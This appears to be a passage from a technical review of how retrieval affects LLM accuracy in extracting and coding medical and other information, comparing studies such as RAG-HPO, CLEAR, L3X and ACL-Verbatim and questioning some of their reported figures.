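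The models invented codes for common concepts as well as obscure ones, and the correlation between a concept's frequency and its invention rate was −0.04. Many of the phrases with the most invented codes were standard blood-test abbreviations, such as "MCV" and "RDW". All three models invented codes slightly more often for supplied phrases than for phrases they quoted themselves, probably because a model choosing its own phrases can skip those it cannot code.

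#### The effect of retrieval

Retrieval almost eliminated invented codes. The table compares retrieval with the quoted-phrase setting. Character overlap is the number of characters that both the model and the gold annotation assign to a concept, divided by the number that either assigns to it, averaged over all concepts.

| Model | Invented codes (%) | Character overlap (%) | Reported precision / recall, quoted phrases | Reported precision / recall, retrieval |
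|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.61 → 0 | 5.39 → 11.66 | 72.25 / 44.97 | 15.59 / 23.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.89 → 0.003 | 8.98 → 14.56 | 68.48 / 55.33 | 20.37 / 25.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.79 → 0.003 | 4.78 → 14.08 | 72.20 / 31.79 | 19.62 / 25.19 |

Each Claude model still invented one code out of roughly 30,000, one for "leptomeningeal enhancement" and the other for "foot drop". Retired codes fell to about 0.6% of distinct codes. Some probably remained because the store itself contained some retired concepts, so a candidate list can be out of date if its source is.

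Character overlap rose for every model and more than doubled for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet. All three models scored higher with retrieval than they had when given the gold phrases but no candidates. This is good evidence that retrieval improved the coding itself as well as removing invalid codes.

The reported precision and recall suggest the opposite, and Born and colleagues conclude that retrieval severely limits recall. But the figures for quoted phrases are hard to believe as coding scores. They would mean that Claude Opus found and correctly coded 55.33% of the gold items, although it correctly coded only 45.31% when given every gold phrase, and finding and coding a phrase can't be easier than coding it alone. The quoted-phrase scores probably count any gold phrase the model found, whatever code it assigned, while the retrieval scores seem to require the right code. If so, most of the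 apparent collapse comes from the change in what counts as correct.

The models also extracted more phrases in the retrieval setting. Judging from the ratio of recall to precision, they output between 125 and 149 items per 100 gold items, compared with 44 to 81 in the quoted-phrase setting. The first retrieval prompt asked only for phrases, so the models had no reason to leave out the ones they could not code. Some of the loss in precision may therefore come from extracting too many phrases, which retrieving better candidates would not fix.

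The LLMs scored low even with retrieval. KIRI, a dictionary-based system that cannot invent codes and that won an earlier competition on these summaries, reached a character overlap of 50.49%. However, KIRI had learned from 204 annotated summaries, while the LLMs had seen none of the annotators' choices. When Born and colleagues gave partial credit for concepts with similar meanings, the LLMs' overlap with retrieval rose to between 41% and 45%, so many of their errors were concepts close in meaning to the correct ones.

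The search may have caused many of the remaining errors. It used only the extracted phrase, without the surrounding text, and an abbreviation such as "MCV" has little in common with the full name of a blood test. Born and colleagues did not report how often the right code was among the five candidates, so it is unclear how many errors came from the search and how many from the choice among candidates. They also did not test retrieval on the gold phrases, which would have excluded errors in phrase extraction.

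### Few invented codes but many wrong ones

An older study, *An evaluation of GPT models for phenotype concept recognition* (2024), seems to contradict the SNOMED CT results. Groza, Caufield and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a list of more than 16,500 abnormalities that doctors use when diagnosing rare genetic diseases. They found so few non-existent codes that they concluded hallucination was not a problem for this task.

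The codes were often wrong, though. Without a list of terms in the prompt, GPT-4's precision was at most 0.41 on 228 research abstracts and 0.47 on 454 short notes from physical examinations. The scoring only required the right code to appear somewhere in the output for a text. GPT-4 gave "Angelman's syndrome", a disease that the HPO does not list, the code for "poor wound healing". It gave "neurofibromatosis type 2" the code for "cerebral hamartoma".

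The difference between the two studies probably has more to do with the numbering systems than with the models. A SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit, so a code with a random last digit fails the check nine times out of ten. HPO codes have no check digit and include long runs of consecutive numbers, so a guess can easily produce a real code for the wrong term instead of an invented code. Repeated runs support this explanation. When Groza and colleagues ran the same GPT-4 prompt five times, 76% of the correct codes appeared in every run, but only 28% of the incorrect ones did.

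A low rate of invented codes is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, and these rates are not comparable between vocabularies. It would be better to report the share of phrases given the right code, and to count real but wrong codes separately from non-existent ones.

#### Putting different term lists in the prompt

Groza and colleagues also tested prompts containing a list of terms and their codes. They used fixed lists instead of a search, so the experiment shows how the choice of candidates affects the result. The table gives GPT-4's scores on the examination notes.

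| Terms in the prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt with the best F1) | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| All 358 terms in the gold annotation | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 1,165 terms, including 45% of the gold terms | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| The gold terms of the research abstracts | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The highest score is an upper limit that no one could expect in a real project, because the list contained every right answer and nothing else. With the larger list, precision rose and recall fell, so F1 barely changed. Using the gold terms from the other dataset halved F1 compared with using no list. GPT-4 evidently relied on the list even when it matched the text poorly, and missed correct answers that it could have produced without it.

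This is a warning about retrieval with low coverage, but a separate search for each phrase should do better than a fixed list because it selects candidates for that phrase. Groza and colleagues suggested this as future work.

### RAG-HPO and its weak baseline

Garcia, Westerfield and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Automated Deep Phenotyping Through Large Language Models Using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built RAG-HPO, a program that searches a store of more than 54,000 phrases, each linked to a Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) code. The LLM first lists the patient's abnormalities. If a listed phrase exactly matches a stored one, the program assigns the stored phrase's code directly. Otherwise, it retrieves the 20 most similar entries and asks the LLM to choose the most specific suitable term, given those entries and the sentence in which the phrase occurred.

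The main comparison uses Llama-3 70B on what the paper describes as 77 published case reports. Retrieval raised precision from 0.13 to 0.84, recall from 0.12 to 0.78, and F1 from 0.12 to 0.80. The published counts imply a somewhat smaller gain. RAG-HPO had 223 true positives, 58 false positives and 85 false negatives, giving a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.72. The reported 0.84 and 0.78 match the scores on the study's full set of 112 cases, so the paper may have used those scores here.

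The number of cases is also uncertain. A figure caption in the paper gives it as 20, which fits the data better than 77. The full set averaged 16 gold terms per case, and the comparison involved 308 terms, which is 15.4 per case with 20 cases but four with 77.

Neither discrepancy could account for such a large improvement, but the baseline was very weak. According to Garcia and colleagues, Llama-3 found the relevant phrases equally well with and without retrieval. Its low score without retrieval came from having to recall seven-digit codes, which few developers would require in practice. A fairer baseline would have let the model write each term's name and used a program to look up the code. Another would have used the top search result without asking the model to choose.

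Three dictionary-based programs are a harder test for RAG-HPO than Llama-3 alone. On the 112 cases, the best of them, FastHPOCR, had an F1 of 0.48, against 0.80 for RAG-HPO. This lead of 0.32 is less than half of RAG-HPO's 0.68 gain over Llama-3 alone, but it is still large, and RAG-HPO found about two-thirds more correct terms than FastHPOCR. Some of the lead must come from the LLM's ability to recognize which findings apply to the patient, and some from the extra phrases that Garcia and colleagues had added to their store, so the experiment cannot show how much is due to retrieval.

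Of RAG-HPO's 256 remaining false positives, only seven were codes that do not exist. Another 163 were related to the right term, and 86 were unrelated to it. For "healed tongue lacerations", RAG-HPO chose the code for an inflamed tongue instead of the one for a cut inside the mouth. Garcia and colleagues explain that the LLM had to choose a term from the list, which sometimes led to nonsensical choices when the search returned nothing relevant. The seven invented codes suggest that the LLM was instructed to choose from the list but that no program enforced this.

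Garcia, Westerfield and colleagues (2025) later published a journal version under the same title in *Genome Medicine*. The result still reflects a 2024 model, Llama-3, and current models have probably memorized more codes. However, the SNOMED CT study shows that they haven't memorized nearly enough to make a candidate list unnecessary.

### What the model's choice adds to the search

The search already ranks the candidates, so a program could take the first one. This baseline also cannot invent codes, and it costs much less. Garda and Leser (2026) compared it with a pipeline in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, chose from the top ten candidates. They supplied the gold phrases and used their own search method, BELXTR, which compares names piece by piece. The table shows the percentage of phrases that received the right code.

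| Dataset | First search result | GPT-4o chooses from ten |
|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 73.89 | 75.37 |
| BC5CDR, diseases | 76.12 | 78.77 |
| BC5CDR, chemicals | 89.04 | 91.23 |
| NLM-Chem, chemicals | 70.18 | 80.23 |
| GNormPlus, genes | 81.72 | 87.21 |
| NLM-Gene, genes | 78.65 | 75.96 |
| S800, species | 85.92 | 81.69 |
| Linnaeus, species | 59.57 | 70.21 |

GPT-4o improved the result on six of the eight datasets, and the average gain across all eight was 3.2 points. These gains are far smaller than RAG-HPO's gain over Llama-3 alone, which suggests that most of the benefit in such a pipeline can come from the search.

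The fall on NLM-Gene occurred because GPT-4o received only the sentence containing the gene, which often did not mention the species. Many species have genes with the same name, and each version has its own code. When the species was missing, GPT-4o either gave no usable answer or chose the gene of a common species, such as human or mouse. BELXTR had access to more of the surrounding text. Garda and Leser acknowledge that a newer model or a wider context might reverse this result.

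The LLM helped much more when the search was poor. An earlier search method put the right gene first for 39.12% of phrases in NLM-Gene, and GPT-4o raised this to 69.17%. BELXTR exceeded 69.17% without help from an LLM. A project with weak results may therefore gain more from a better search than from a better model to choose among the candidates.

### Invented names in generated workflows

The same pattern appears outside medicine. Béchard and Marquez Ayala, at the software company ServiceNow, trained models to turn a request such as "when a new issue arrives, log the time" into a list of steps for an office system. The task is closer to writing code than to extracting information, but it also requires every name in the output to exist. There are tens of thousands of possible steps, and customers can add their own.

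One experiment compared four sizes of StarCoderBase, a 2023 code-writing model, trained with and without a search that suggests steps and database tables. The test set had 157 requests from expert users. Step overlap measures how well the output steps match the expected ones, regardless of order.

| Model size (parameters) | Invented steps (%) | Invented tables (%) | Step overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
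| 1 billion | 15.7 → 7.2 | 19.2 → 4.4 | 64.5 → 61.9 |
| 3 billion | 14.0 → 1.7 | 21.4 → 3.0 | 64.8 → 64.1 |
| 7 billion | 13.7 → 1.9 | 20.6 → 4.2 | 66.9 → 67.2 |
| 15.5 billion | 16.0 → 4.0 | 19.4 → 1.6 | 66.2 → 66.7 |

Retrieval reduced invented steps by 8 to 12 percentage points, but the output matched the expected steps no better than before. On balance, the models seem to have replaced nonexistent names with real but wrong ones, or left those steps out. In one example, the search did not return the step for sending a Slack message, so the model used a general notification step. Retrieval did improve the models' choice of the event that starts the workflow, by 1.1 to 11.7 points.

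A second test used requests from five other deployments, where up to 76% of the steps were absent from the training data. The 7-billion-parameter model had a step overlap of 71.4% with suggestions and 62.9% without them. The share of invented steps hardly changed (1.8% with suggestions, 2.0% without), because the model without suggestions mostly used steps from its training data. This pattern for steps, with more correct ones but about as many invented ones, is the reverse of the first test. Retrieval did reduce the share of invented tables, from 42.8% to 6.6%. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the model was trained with suggestions and removing them put it at a disadvantage.

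The search returned only about three-quarters of the necessary steps. *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (Marquez Ayala, Bechard and colleagues, 2025) simulated a perfect search by including every expected step in the suggestions. On 108 requests, the similarity between the generated and expected outlines rose by 1.3 to 4.2 points, depending on the model, with the largest gain for GPT-4o, from 70.5 to 74.7. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from how the models used the suggestions and arranged the steps, though all of these models are now old.

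### Codes that the text does not justify

Even with a perfect list of candidates, a model must still judge whether the text supports any of the codes. Liu and colleagues examined errors in this judgment in a pipeline that works differently from the ones above. A small LLM, Llama-3-8B, summarizes a passage as short claims and writes the names of the concepts they involve. A program replaces each name with the most similar term in the ontology if the similarity is high enough. GPT-4o-mini then removes irrelevant concepts and can propose missing ones. The model never chooses from a list of alternatives, so the results do not test that step, but they show which errors remain when a program matches the output to real terms.

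The researchers checked 20 passages by hand. These passages had 37 gold concepts, all biological processes, and the pipeline had produced 104 apparent false positives.

| Cause of the apparent error | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Valid concept missing from the gold annotation | 17.3 |
| Partial evidence stretched into a broader claim | 29.8 |
| Inference beyond what the passage supports | 26.9 |
| A word in the passage triggered an irrelevant concept | 10.6 |
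| Concept too general or too specific | 10.6 |
| Related concept with a different meaning | 4.8 |

About 69% of the true errors came from reading too much into the passage (second and third rows). Under the definition used here, these items are hallucinated because the source text does not support them. They all have valid codes, so a check for non-existent codes would miss them. The sample is small, and the task makes such errors more likely because it asks for implied concepts as well as stated ones. The proportions could be quite different for a task that codes only explicit mentions.

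Filtering improved precision but reduced recall. On the full sample of 500 passages about biological processes, GPT-4o-mini's checks raised precision from 6.3% to 20.3% and lowered recall from 62.4% to 40.1%. On 228 abstracts annotated with HPO terms, precision rose from 53.0% to 70.7% and recall fell from 53.0% to 44.9%.

A filter also needs a clear rule about what to code. When Born and colleagues prepared their gold annotation, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 remove doubtful links that their software had proposed. The model deleted the code for vomiting from a note that said "no vomiting", although their guidelines allowed codes for negated findings. A candidate list would not have prevented this deletion, because the code was valid and matched the phrase.

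## Experiments that replace the whole document with retrieved passages

Retrieved source passages replace the document in the prompt, whereas retrieved codes, definitions and annotated examples are added alongside it. Replacing the document limits recall because the model cannot extract information from passages the retriever misses. The fair baseline is a model that reads the whole document, but some experiments do not include this comparison.

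### Searching clinical notes by entity

Lopez, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction*, tested a system called CLEAR on notes from Stanford Hospital. For each note, an LLM decided whether a condition or circumstance, such as depression or homelessness, was present, absent or uncertain. CLEAR looks for phrases that name the target:

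1. List the entities. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, reads the notes in short pieces and lists every clinical entity.
2. Keep the relevant ones. A program keeps entities whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 with the target, and GPT-4 then removes any that don't fit.
3. Add synonyms from the UMLS and from GPT-4.
4. Cut out the text. The program finds each of these phrases in the note and takes 150 words on either side.
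5. Extract. The LLM labels each extract separately.

Lopez and colleagues compared CLEAR with the full note and with an embedding search that ranks 490-token chunks of the note by their similarity to a definition of the target. The figures are averages across models.

| Method | F1 | Input tokens per note | Model calls per note | Seconds per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 0.90 | 1,100 | 1.68 | 4.95 |
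| Embedding search, top five chunks | 0.86 | 3,800 | 4.94 | 17.41 |
| Full note | 0.79 | 6,100 | 4.18 | 20.08 |

The abstract describes this as a test on 18 variables, six LLMs and 20,000 clinical notes. Most of those notes had no human labels and were used to train a smaller model. The comparison of the three methods covers 13 variables from patients treated for opioid addiction. The test set was drawn from 420 hand-labelled notes, and the comparison uses only the longer half of that set, where retrieval has the most text to remove.

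In the "full note" baseline, models with short input limits received the note in pieces, and a program combined their answers. GPT-4, the strongest model, could read each note at once. Its F1 was 0.97 with CLEAR, 0.90 with the full note and 0.88 with the embedding search, so ordinary retrieval did slightly worse than no retrieval.

Flan-T5 scored 0.91, 0.88 and 0.88. The overall average on full notes was 0.79, so the other four models must have averaged about 0.74. That is hard to reconcile with the article's statement that GPT-4 had the largest performance gap, unless the statement refers only to the embedding search. The main text reports F1 but not precision or recall, so it is unclear whether the full notes led to more false positives or more missed conditions.

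The choice of test notes may also have favoured CLEAR. To get enough positive cases, the researchers picked notes that contained certain keywords or came from patients with a relevant diagnosis code. CLEAR also searches by keyword, and notes that describe homelessness without any of the usual words are probably rarer in this test set than among a hospital's notes.

Lopez and colleagues attribute CLEAR's advantage to its shorter extracts and to the embedding search ranking important chunks too low. But when they lengthened CLEAR's extracts and shortened the embedding chunks until CLEAR supplied more text than the embedding search, CLEAR's F1 with the model Mixtral rose by 0.01 and the embedding search's fell by 0.02. This casts doubt on the first explanation and suggests that finding the right place in the note matters more than keeping the prompt short.

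The results depended heavily on the search phrases. GPT-4's extraction F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.86 when the researchers skipped the first step and searched only for synonyms from the UMLS and GPT-4. The drop was at most 0.02 for seven variables, including homelessness and liver disease, but 0.40 for substance use disorder, presumably because clinicians describe drug use in many ways that no list of synonyms includes.

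### Passages in place of whole research papers

*Fine-tuning and structured prompting strategies for question answering* (Tao, Satija and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result on documents of similar length. The study asked 16 questions about each of 150 papers on HIV drug resistance, such as how many people gave samples for sequencing and which drugs they had taken before. The median paper had about 5,800 tokens. In the baseline, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models were given the full text. In the retrieval setting, the prompt replaced the paper with the five chunks most similar to each question, each about 1,800 characters long.

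Accuracy, precision and F1 were lower with retrieval for all three models. Recall was slightly higher for all three, but the difference was statistically significant only for the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B. Tao and colleagues had not expected retrieval to help, because every paper fitted easily into the prompt. They also found almost no relation between a paper's length and the accuracy of the answers, so there was little distraction from extra text for retrieval to remove.

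Surprisingly, removing text lowered precision but not recall, perhaps because some questions had no answer. Only 68% of the test papers reported virus sequences from patients, and for the rest the correct answer to most of the other questions was "not reported". This is clear from the full paper but may not be from a passage about antiviral drugs. A model given only that passage may be more likely to give an answer, which would help recall when the paper contains one but lower precision when it doesn't. Tao and colleagues did not test this explanation. It would also be weaker if the program pooled the chunks for all 16 questions, as its removal of duplicates suggests, because the prompt would then have contained much of the paper.

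When given the full text, models sometimes produced wrong answers in which every word came from the source. One paper listed drugs to which patients' viruses were resistant, and the models reported them as drugs the patients had taken. Another described an untreated infant whose mother was taking three HIV drugs, and the models reported that the infant was taking them. Either mistake would be easier to make from a short passage containing the drug names.

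Tao and colleagues also tested prompts that combined the full text with if-then rules they had written for each question, based on 250 other papers. For every model, recall was higher with these rules than with retrieval.

### Newer models and longer prompts

The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones can process far more text. The most relevant recent test is *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), which covers 68 patients, 65 of whom have more than 50,000 tokens of notes. It compared giving the model the recent part of each patient's record with giving it up to 50 documents, or about 50,000 tokens, selected by an embedding search. The table shows how much the search raised fact recall, the share of relevant facts that appeared in the model's answers.

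| Model | Gain in fact recall |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.06 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0.03 |

These models are all cheap, and cheap models gained the most. The overall conclusion was that retrieval matched the recall of long prompts at a lower cost. At Claude Opus 4.7 prices, the 50-document limit would save about $837, or 86% of the cost of running the benchmark. Letting an AI agent run its own searches did not improve recall further.

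For stronger models, the gap in recall between retrieval and long prompts has nearly closed, and the main remaining reason to use retrieval is its lower price. However, some of the cheap models' gain may come from retrieving older notes that the recent part of the record left out, rather than from removing distractions. Fact recall also doesn't count invented facts, so the result can't show which method produces fewer of them.

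The effect of retrieval can differ greatly between fields, even when the average score doesn't show it. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Evidence Localization in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026) compared ten retrieved passages with a prompt of up to 8,000 tokens on 13 criteria for joining a clinical trial. Retrieval scored higher on seven criteria, lower on four, and the same on two.

| Criterion | Long prompt | Ten passages |
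|---|---|---|
| Alcohol abuse | 0.744 | 0.897 |
| Drug abuse | 0.824 | 0.926 |
| Heart attack in the past six months | 0.875 | 0.724 |
| Able to make own decisions | 0.691 | 0.590 |
| All 13 criteria, micro-average | 0.885 | 0.891 |

One clear sentence can establish alcohol abuse, and a search can find that sentence. Deciding whether a heart attack was recent takes two dates, which may be in different notes. Notes also seldom state that a patient can make decisions, so a reader has to infer it from the whole record. Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues (2026) report in *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* that standard retrieval also mishandled timing and links between documents at a university hospital in Essen, Germany. However, a prompt of 8,000 tokens is short by current standards, and a model that read the whole record might do better than the results in either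 column.

Small models still have trouble with long documents. In *RAG-X* (2026), a study of questions about clinical guidelines, Qwen2.5-7B had a lower F1 with long guideline text (0.27) than with no document. Llama-3.1-8B was most accurate with retrieval (0.71), but the precision of its wording was highest with the long text. The method that looks better can therefore depend on the measure as well as the model.

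### Long lists of facts from books

Retrieving a few passages cannot work when the answer is a long list scattered over a book. *Recall Them All* (Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum, 2024) gives the example of finding all 57 of Harry Potter's friends in the seven novels. Its system, L3X, separates improving recall from improving precision more clearly than most later work, though it is now mainly of historical interest because it used Llama 3.1-70B.

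The first stage is designed to maximize recall. A program splits the text into overlapping passages of up to 1,000 characters and retrieves 500 of them for a person and a relation, such as "Harry Potter" and "friend". The LLM reads the best 40 passages, two at a time, and lists the names it finds. The program repeats this with five wordings of the query and combines all the lists. In the best version, the program adds passages that yielded many names to the next query to find similar ones.

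The second stage ranks the names, mainly by how often they came up and the LLM's confidence in them, and removes the doubtful ones. The simplest version only removes the lowest-ranked names. Other versions retrieve new passages for each name and check whether those passages support the relation.

The test covered eight relations in 11 books and book series, about 16,000 pages in all. The last two columns show the recall that remains when the program shortens the ranked list until 50% or 80% of the names are correct.

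| Method | First stage: precision / recall | After simple cut-off: precision / recall | Recall at 50% precision | Recall at 80% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages, LLM's memory only | 34.1 / 47.7 | 37.0 / 39.5 | 31.4 | 21.9 |
| Passages, basic ranking | 12.0 / 84.3 | 14.6 / 82.8 | 40.2 | 26.1 |
| Passages, ranking with feedback | 13.7 / 83.6 | 16.0 / 81.0 | 48.6 | 35.9 |

The first stage worked as intended. Its recall was 84%, close to the maximum possible, since the 500 passages contained 88% of the gold names. But about seven of every eight names it listed were wrong.

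The second stage restored much less. The best of the more elaborate checks raised precision only to 20.4% and recall at 50% precision by about one point, to 49.7%. Asking the LLM to confirm each name raised precision to 46.6%, but the LLM rejected so many correct names that recall at 50% precision dropped to 31.7%, about the same as without any passages. Most of L3X's advantage at equal precision came from better passages in the first stage.

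Retrieval also reduced the share of invented names. Names that appear nowhere in the book made up 55.3% of the output from memory, 51.7% with the basic ranking and 40.7% with feedback. But the number of invented names probably rose, because the lists became several times longer. Average precision and recall suggest that the LLM listed about 1.4 names for every gold name from memory and about six with feedback, which would mean roughly three times as many invented names. This estimate is rough because the averages cover lists of very different lengths.

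On a second dataset, built from web pages about companies and famous people, recall exceeded the ceiling set by retrieval. The retrieved passages contained only 65% of the gold names, but recall with the basic ranking was 70.6% because the LLM supplied others from memory. Precision was 4.1%. Memory is less useful for obscure texts. On the Void Trilogy, a science-fiction series that few websites discuss, the LLM's recall was 12% without passages and 82% with them.

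In *High-coverage Information Extraction from Web and Narrative Texts*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on L3X, Singhania (2025) credits the system with "substantially higher recall while maintaining good precision". The 2024 figures support the claim about recall. Precision is good only after the program discards part of the list, which lowers recall by about 34 points. The remaining list still has more correct names than the LLM could give from memory at the same precision.

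The 2024 experiments did not include a model given the entire book. Some current models could fit a whole novel into one prompt. Testing them this way would show whether they find more of the 57 friends than a model given 40 short passages at a time, and how many false ones they return.

### Passages and documents that lack the answer

A search returns the nearest passages even when none is relevant, in which case the extractor should return nothing. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, measured how well models do this. They built a system that answers questions about research papers on language technology by copying passages word for word, which rules out invented text. To test it, they retrieved five chunks for each of 20 queries and marked the relevant words by hand. Of the 100 chunks, 53 contained nothing relevant.

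The table shows precision and recall for individual words. The second prompt for Mistral Small encouraged it to select more evidence. ModernBERT is a small model with 150 million parameters that the researchers trained for this task on labels from a larger LLM.

| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Mistral Small, default prompt | 40.4 | 56.0 | 46.9 |
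| Mistral Small, broader prompt | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 |
| ModernBERT | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |

With the broader prompt, Mistral Small returned nothing for only 35 chunks, so it must have copied text from at least 18 irrelevant ones. ModernBERT returned nothing for 60, so it must have skipped at least seven chunks that contained evidence. One query was about how many training examples remained after downsampling (discarding some of the data) in work on hate speech. A retrieved chunk gave many dataset sizes but did not mention downsampling, and four of the models still copied irrelevant text or tables from it.

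The test is small, and the researchers annotated it themselves without measuring how well they agreed, but it casts doubt on an assumption behind CLEAR. Lopez and colleagues designed their search to favour recall because, they argue, the LLM can deal with irrelevant passages later but cannot recover missing ones. They are usually right about missing passages, but how well irrelevant ones are handled depends on the extractor. A general-purpose LLM with a permissive prompt may handle them poorly.

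#### Whether high recall is a sign of hallucination

In *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction*, Yoon, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) studied how models handle values missing from the text, without using retrieval. They split eight US hydropower licences into 209 chunks of about 1,000 words and asked seven models for the same 17 values from every chunk, such as the dam's name and the minimum water flow. Each chunk contains only some of these values, so the models should often have left fields blank. Yoon and colleagues conclude that very high recall indicates hallucination. Their results for the simplest prompt can be used to test this claim.

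| Model | Precision | Recall | Output per 100 gold values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.211 | 0.975 | 462 |
| Llama 1B | 0.189 | 0.987 | 522 |
| Llama 3B | 0.210 | 0.950 | 452 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.629 | 0.490 | 78 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.697 | 0.575 | 82 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.691 | 0.862 | 125 |
| Llama 70B | 0.586 | 0.875 | 149 |

The three smallest models fit the claim. They filled in more than four values for each one in the answer key, which gave them nearly perfect recall and very low precision. Qwen 32B does not fit, because it had far higher recall than Qwen 14B and also higher precision. Inventing values for fields that are blank in the key does not raise recall. A model that always answers and a good model will both have high recall, but the model that always answers will also have low precision or produce far more values than the key contains.

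Much of the other evidence for the claim comes from a second step, in which each model reviewed the values it had extracted and rejected the unsupported ones. After this step, the three smallest models and Qwen 14B had a recall of exactly 1.000. Qwen 14B's recall had been 0.490, and deleting values cannot raise recall, so the scoring must have changed between the two steps, perhaps by leaving out the fields that the model had missed.

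The same problem affects the paper's best-known result, that checking starts to work at 14 billion parameters. Qwen 14B's F1 appeared to rise from 0.551 to 0.640 under the strictest check. If its recall under that check was really no higher than 0.490, its F1 was at most 0.48, so the check lowered F1.

The precision figures may be too low. GPT-4o mini wrote the answer key, with instructions to include only values that the text stated explicitly, so some values counted as false may be correct ones that it left out. Such omissions could hardly explain a precision of 0.2, but they leave the share of invented values unknown. Yoon and colleagues also tried asking the models first whether each field was present and only then for its value. The F1 of the three largest models fell to about 0.05. A drop that large looks more like a fault in the program than errors in judging which fields were present,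 so the method still needs a proper test.

### Is missed evidence the greater danger?

*Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who build clinical AI tools worry about hallucinations when they should worry about omissions. A doctor can check a false statement if it links to the note it supposedly came from, but the only sure way to find an omission is to read the whole record, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. All eight clinicians whom Roberts had interviewed so far for another study raised hallucination as a concern, but none had thought seriously about omissions until asked.

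Roberts and colleagues predict that hallucinations will become rarer but missed evidence will remain if LLMs keep improving quickly and the core methods of search keep improving slowly. Many systems still rely on word-match methods such as BM25. In 2020, a basic system from the 1960s won the first round of a competition to search research on COVID-19, though newer methods had clearly overtaken it by the third round, when data for tuning them was available. Roberts and colleagues concede that longer prompts will help, but patients' records are growing too. They know of no large study of the harm that omissions cause.

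The forecast is the weaker part. If the search were the main cause of omissions, a model that read much more of the record should recall more facts, but long prompts had no such advantage in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*. This suggests that models leave out many facts they have read, although the comparison is imperfect because the longest records may not have fitted into the prompt. In L3X, the search covered 88% of the gold names and the LLM listed most of them, so the obstacle was the false names.

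Links to sources are also a weaker safeguard than the argument requires. Roberts and colleagues themselves mention that few users check them. A reader who did check would catch the error about the infant in Tao and colleagues' study only by noticing that the source sentence, which contains all the drug names, is about the mother.

Despite these objections, omissions are still hard to see, whether the search or the LLM causes them. They are easier to spot in extraction than in open-ended summaries, because a fixed list of fields shows which ones are blank. But a blank doesn't show whether the value is missing from the record or only from the retrieved passages. A hospital could estimate how often each happens by having clinicians fill in the same fields from a sample of complete records, without the tool. With records of 50,000 tokens or more, even a few dozen would take a lot of reading.

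## Experiments that vary the number of retrieved items

Raising *k*, the number of retrieved items, is the simplest way to recover values that a search missed. Some experiments vary only *k*, which shows where extra items stop helping. Beyond that point, scores may level off, meaning the extra items use more compute but do no net harm, or they may fall because the extra items make the output worse. Papers sometimes explain level scores with arguments that would only explain falling ones.

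### Short reference entries in Australian aged care

*Evaluating RAG Configurations for Clinical Information Extraction from EHR Notes* (Vithanage, Duong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on an extraction task. The study used nursing notes written between 2019 and 2021 at 40 aged-care homes in New South Wales. Such notes are hurried and full of local abbreviations. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, labelled them for items from a 36-item frailty index (100 test notes), risk factors for malnutrition (300 notes) and agitation in dementia (200 notes).

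Each prompt contained three fixed, hand-picked examples and the *k* closest entries from a "knowledge file" for the task. Each sample entry pairs a definition with a label. One defines transfer problems as difficulty moving from one position to another, such as from a bed to a chair. The table shows how much each score rose between *k* = 1 and *k* = 5.

| Task | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
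|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frailty | 23% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Malnutrition | 11% | 15% | 11% | 13% |
| Agitation | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Retrieving 10, 15 or 20 entries brought no further significant gain on any task.

Recall may have risen because a note can mention several problems, while each definition covers only one. Precision rose about as much, perhaps because the model, when given a single entry, had assigned that entry's label even when it didn't fit.

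Vithanage and colleagues attribute the plateau to noise from less relevant entries and to the "lost in the middle" effect. Either should lower performance, but they report no decline. A simpler explanation is that five entries usually contained everything the model needed. There was also little room for improvement, since the best F1 scores in the study were about 97% on every task. The flat results suggest that 15 extra definitions do little harm, even to a small model, although a test on 100 notes could easily miss a loss of two or three points.

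#### Possible overlap with the test notes

The researchers built the knowledge files from the same annotated datasets that supplied the test notes, and they do not say whether they excluded the test notes. If a file had contained whole test notes with their answers, the closest entry would usually have been the note itself, and *k* = 1 would have scored very well. It did not, so that kind of overlap is unlikely.

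One paragraph of the paper describes the entries differently, as definitions, symptoms and common keywords taken from the notes, each mapped to a label. Entries of this kind would fit the results better. If some of these phrases came from test notes, a note with four labels could match four entries. Scores would then rise between *k* = 1 and *k* = 5 and level off, as they did. An F1 of 97% is surprisingly high for such a small model on notes like these, so someone should repeat the test with a file built only from notes outside the test set.

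The paper is also inconsistent about which values of *k* it tested. The methods section lists 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20, but the discussion adds 3. If the researchers did not test 3, the plateau could begin anywhere from 2 to 5. The results table ranks MedCPT as the best embedding model, with an F1 of 97.02%, while the discussion recommends bge-m3, which scored 95.01%. The scores for bge-m3 are identical under two search setups, and its precision and recall give an F1 of 95.86%, so the table probably contains a copying error. The problems with the embedding results matter little for the choice of *k*, because the differences between embedding models were not significant.

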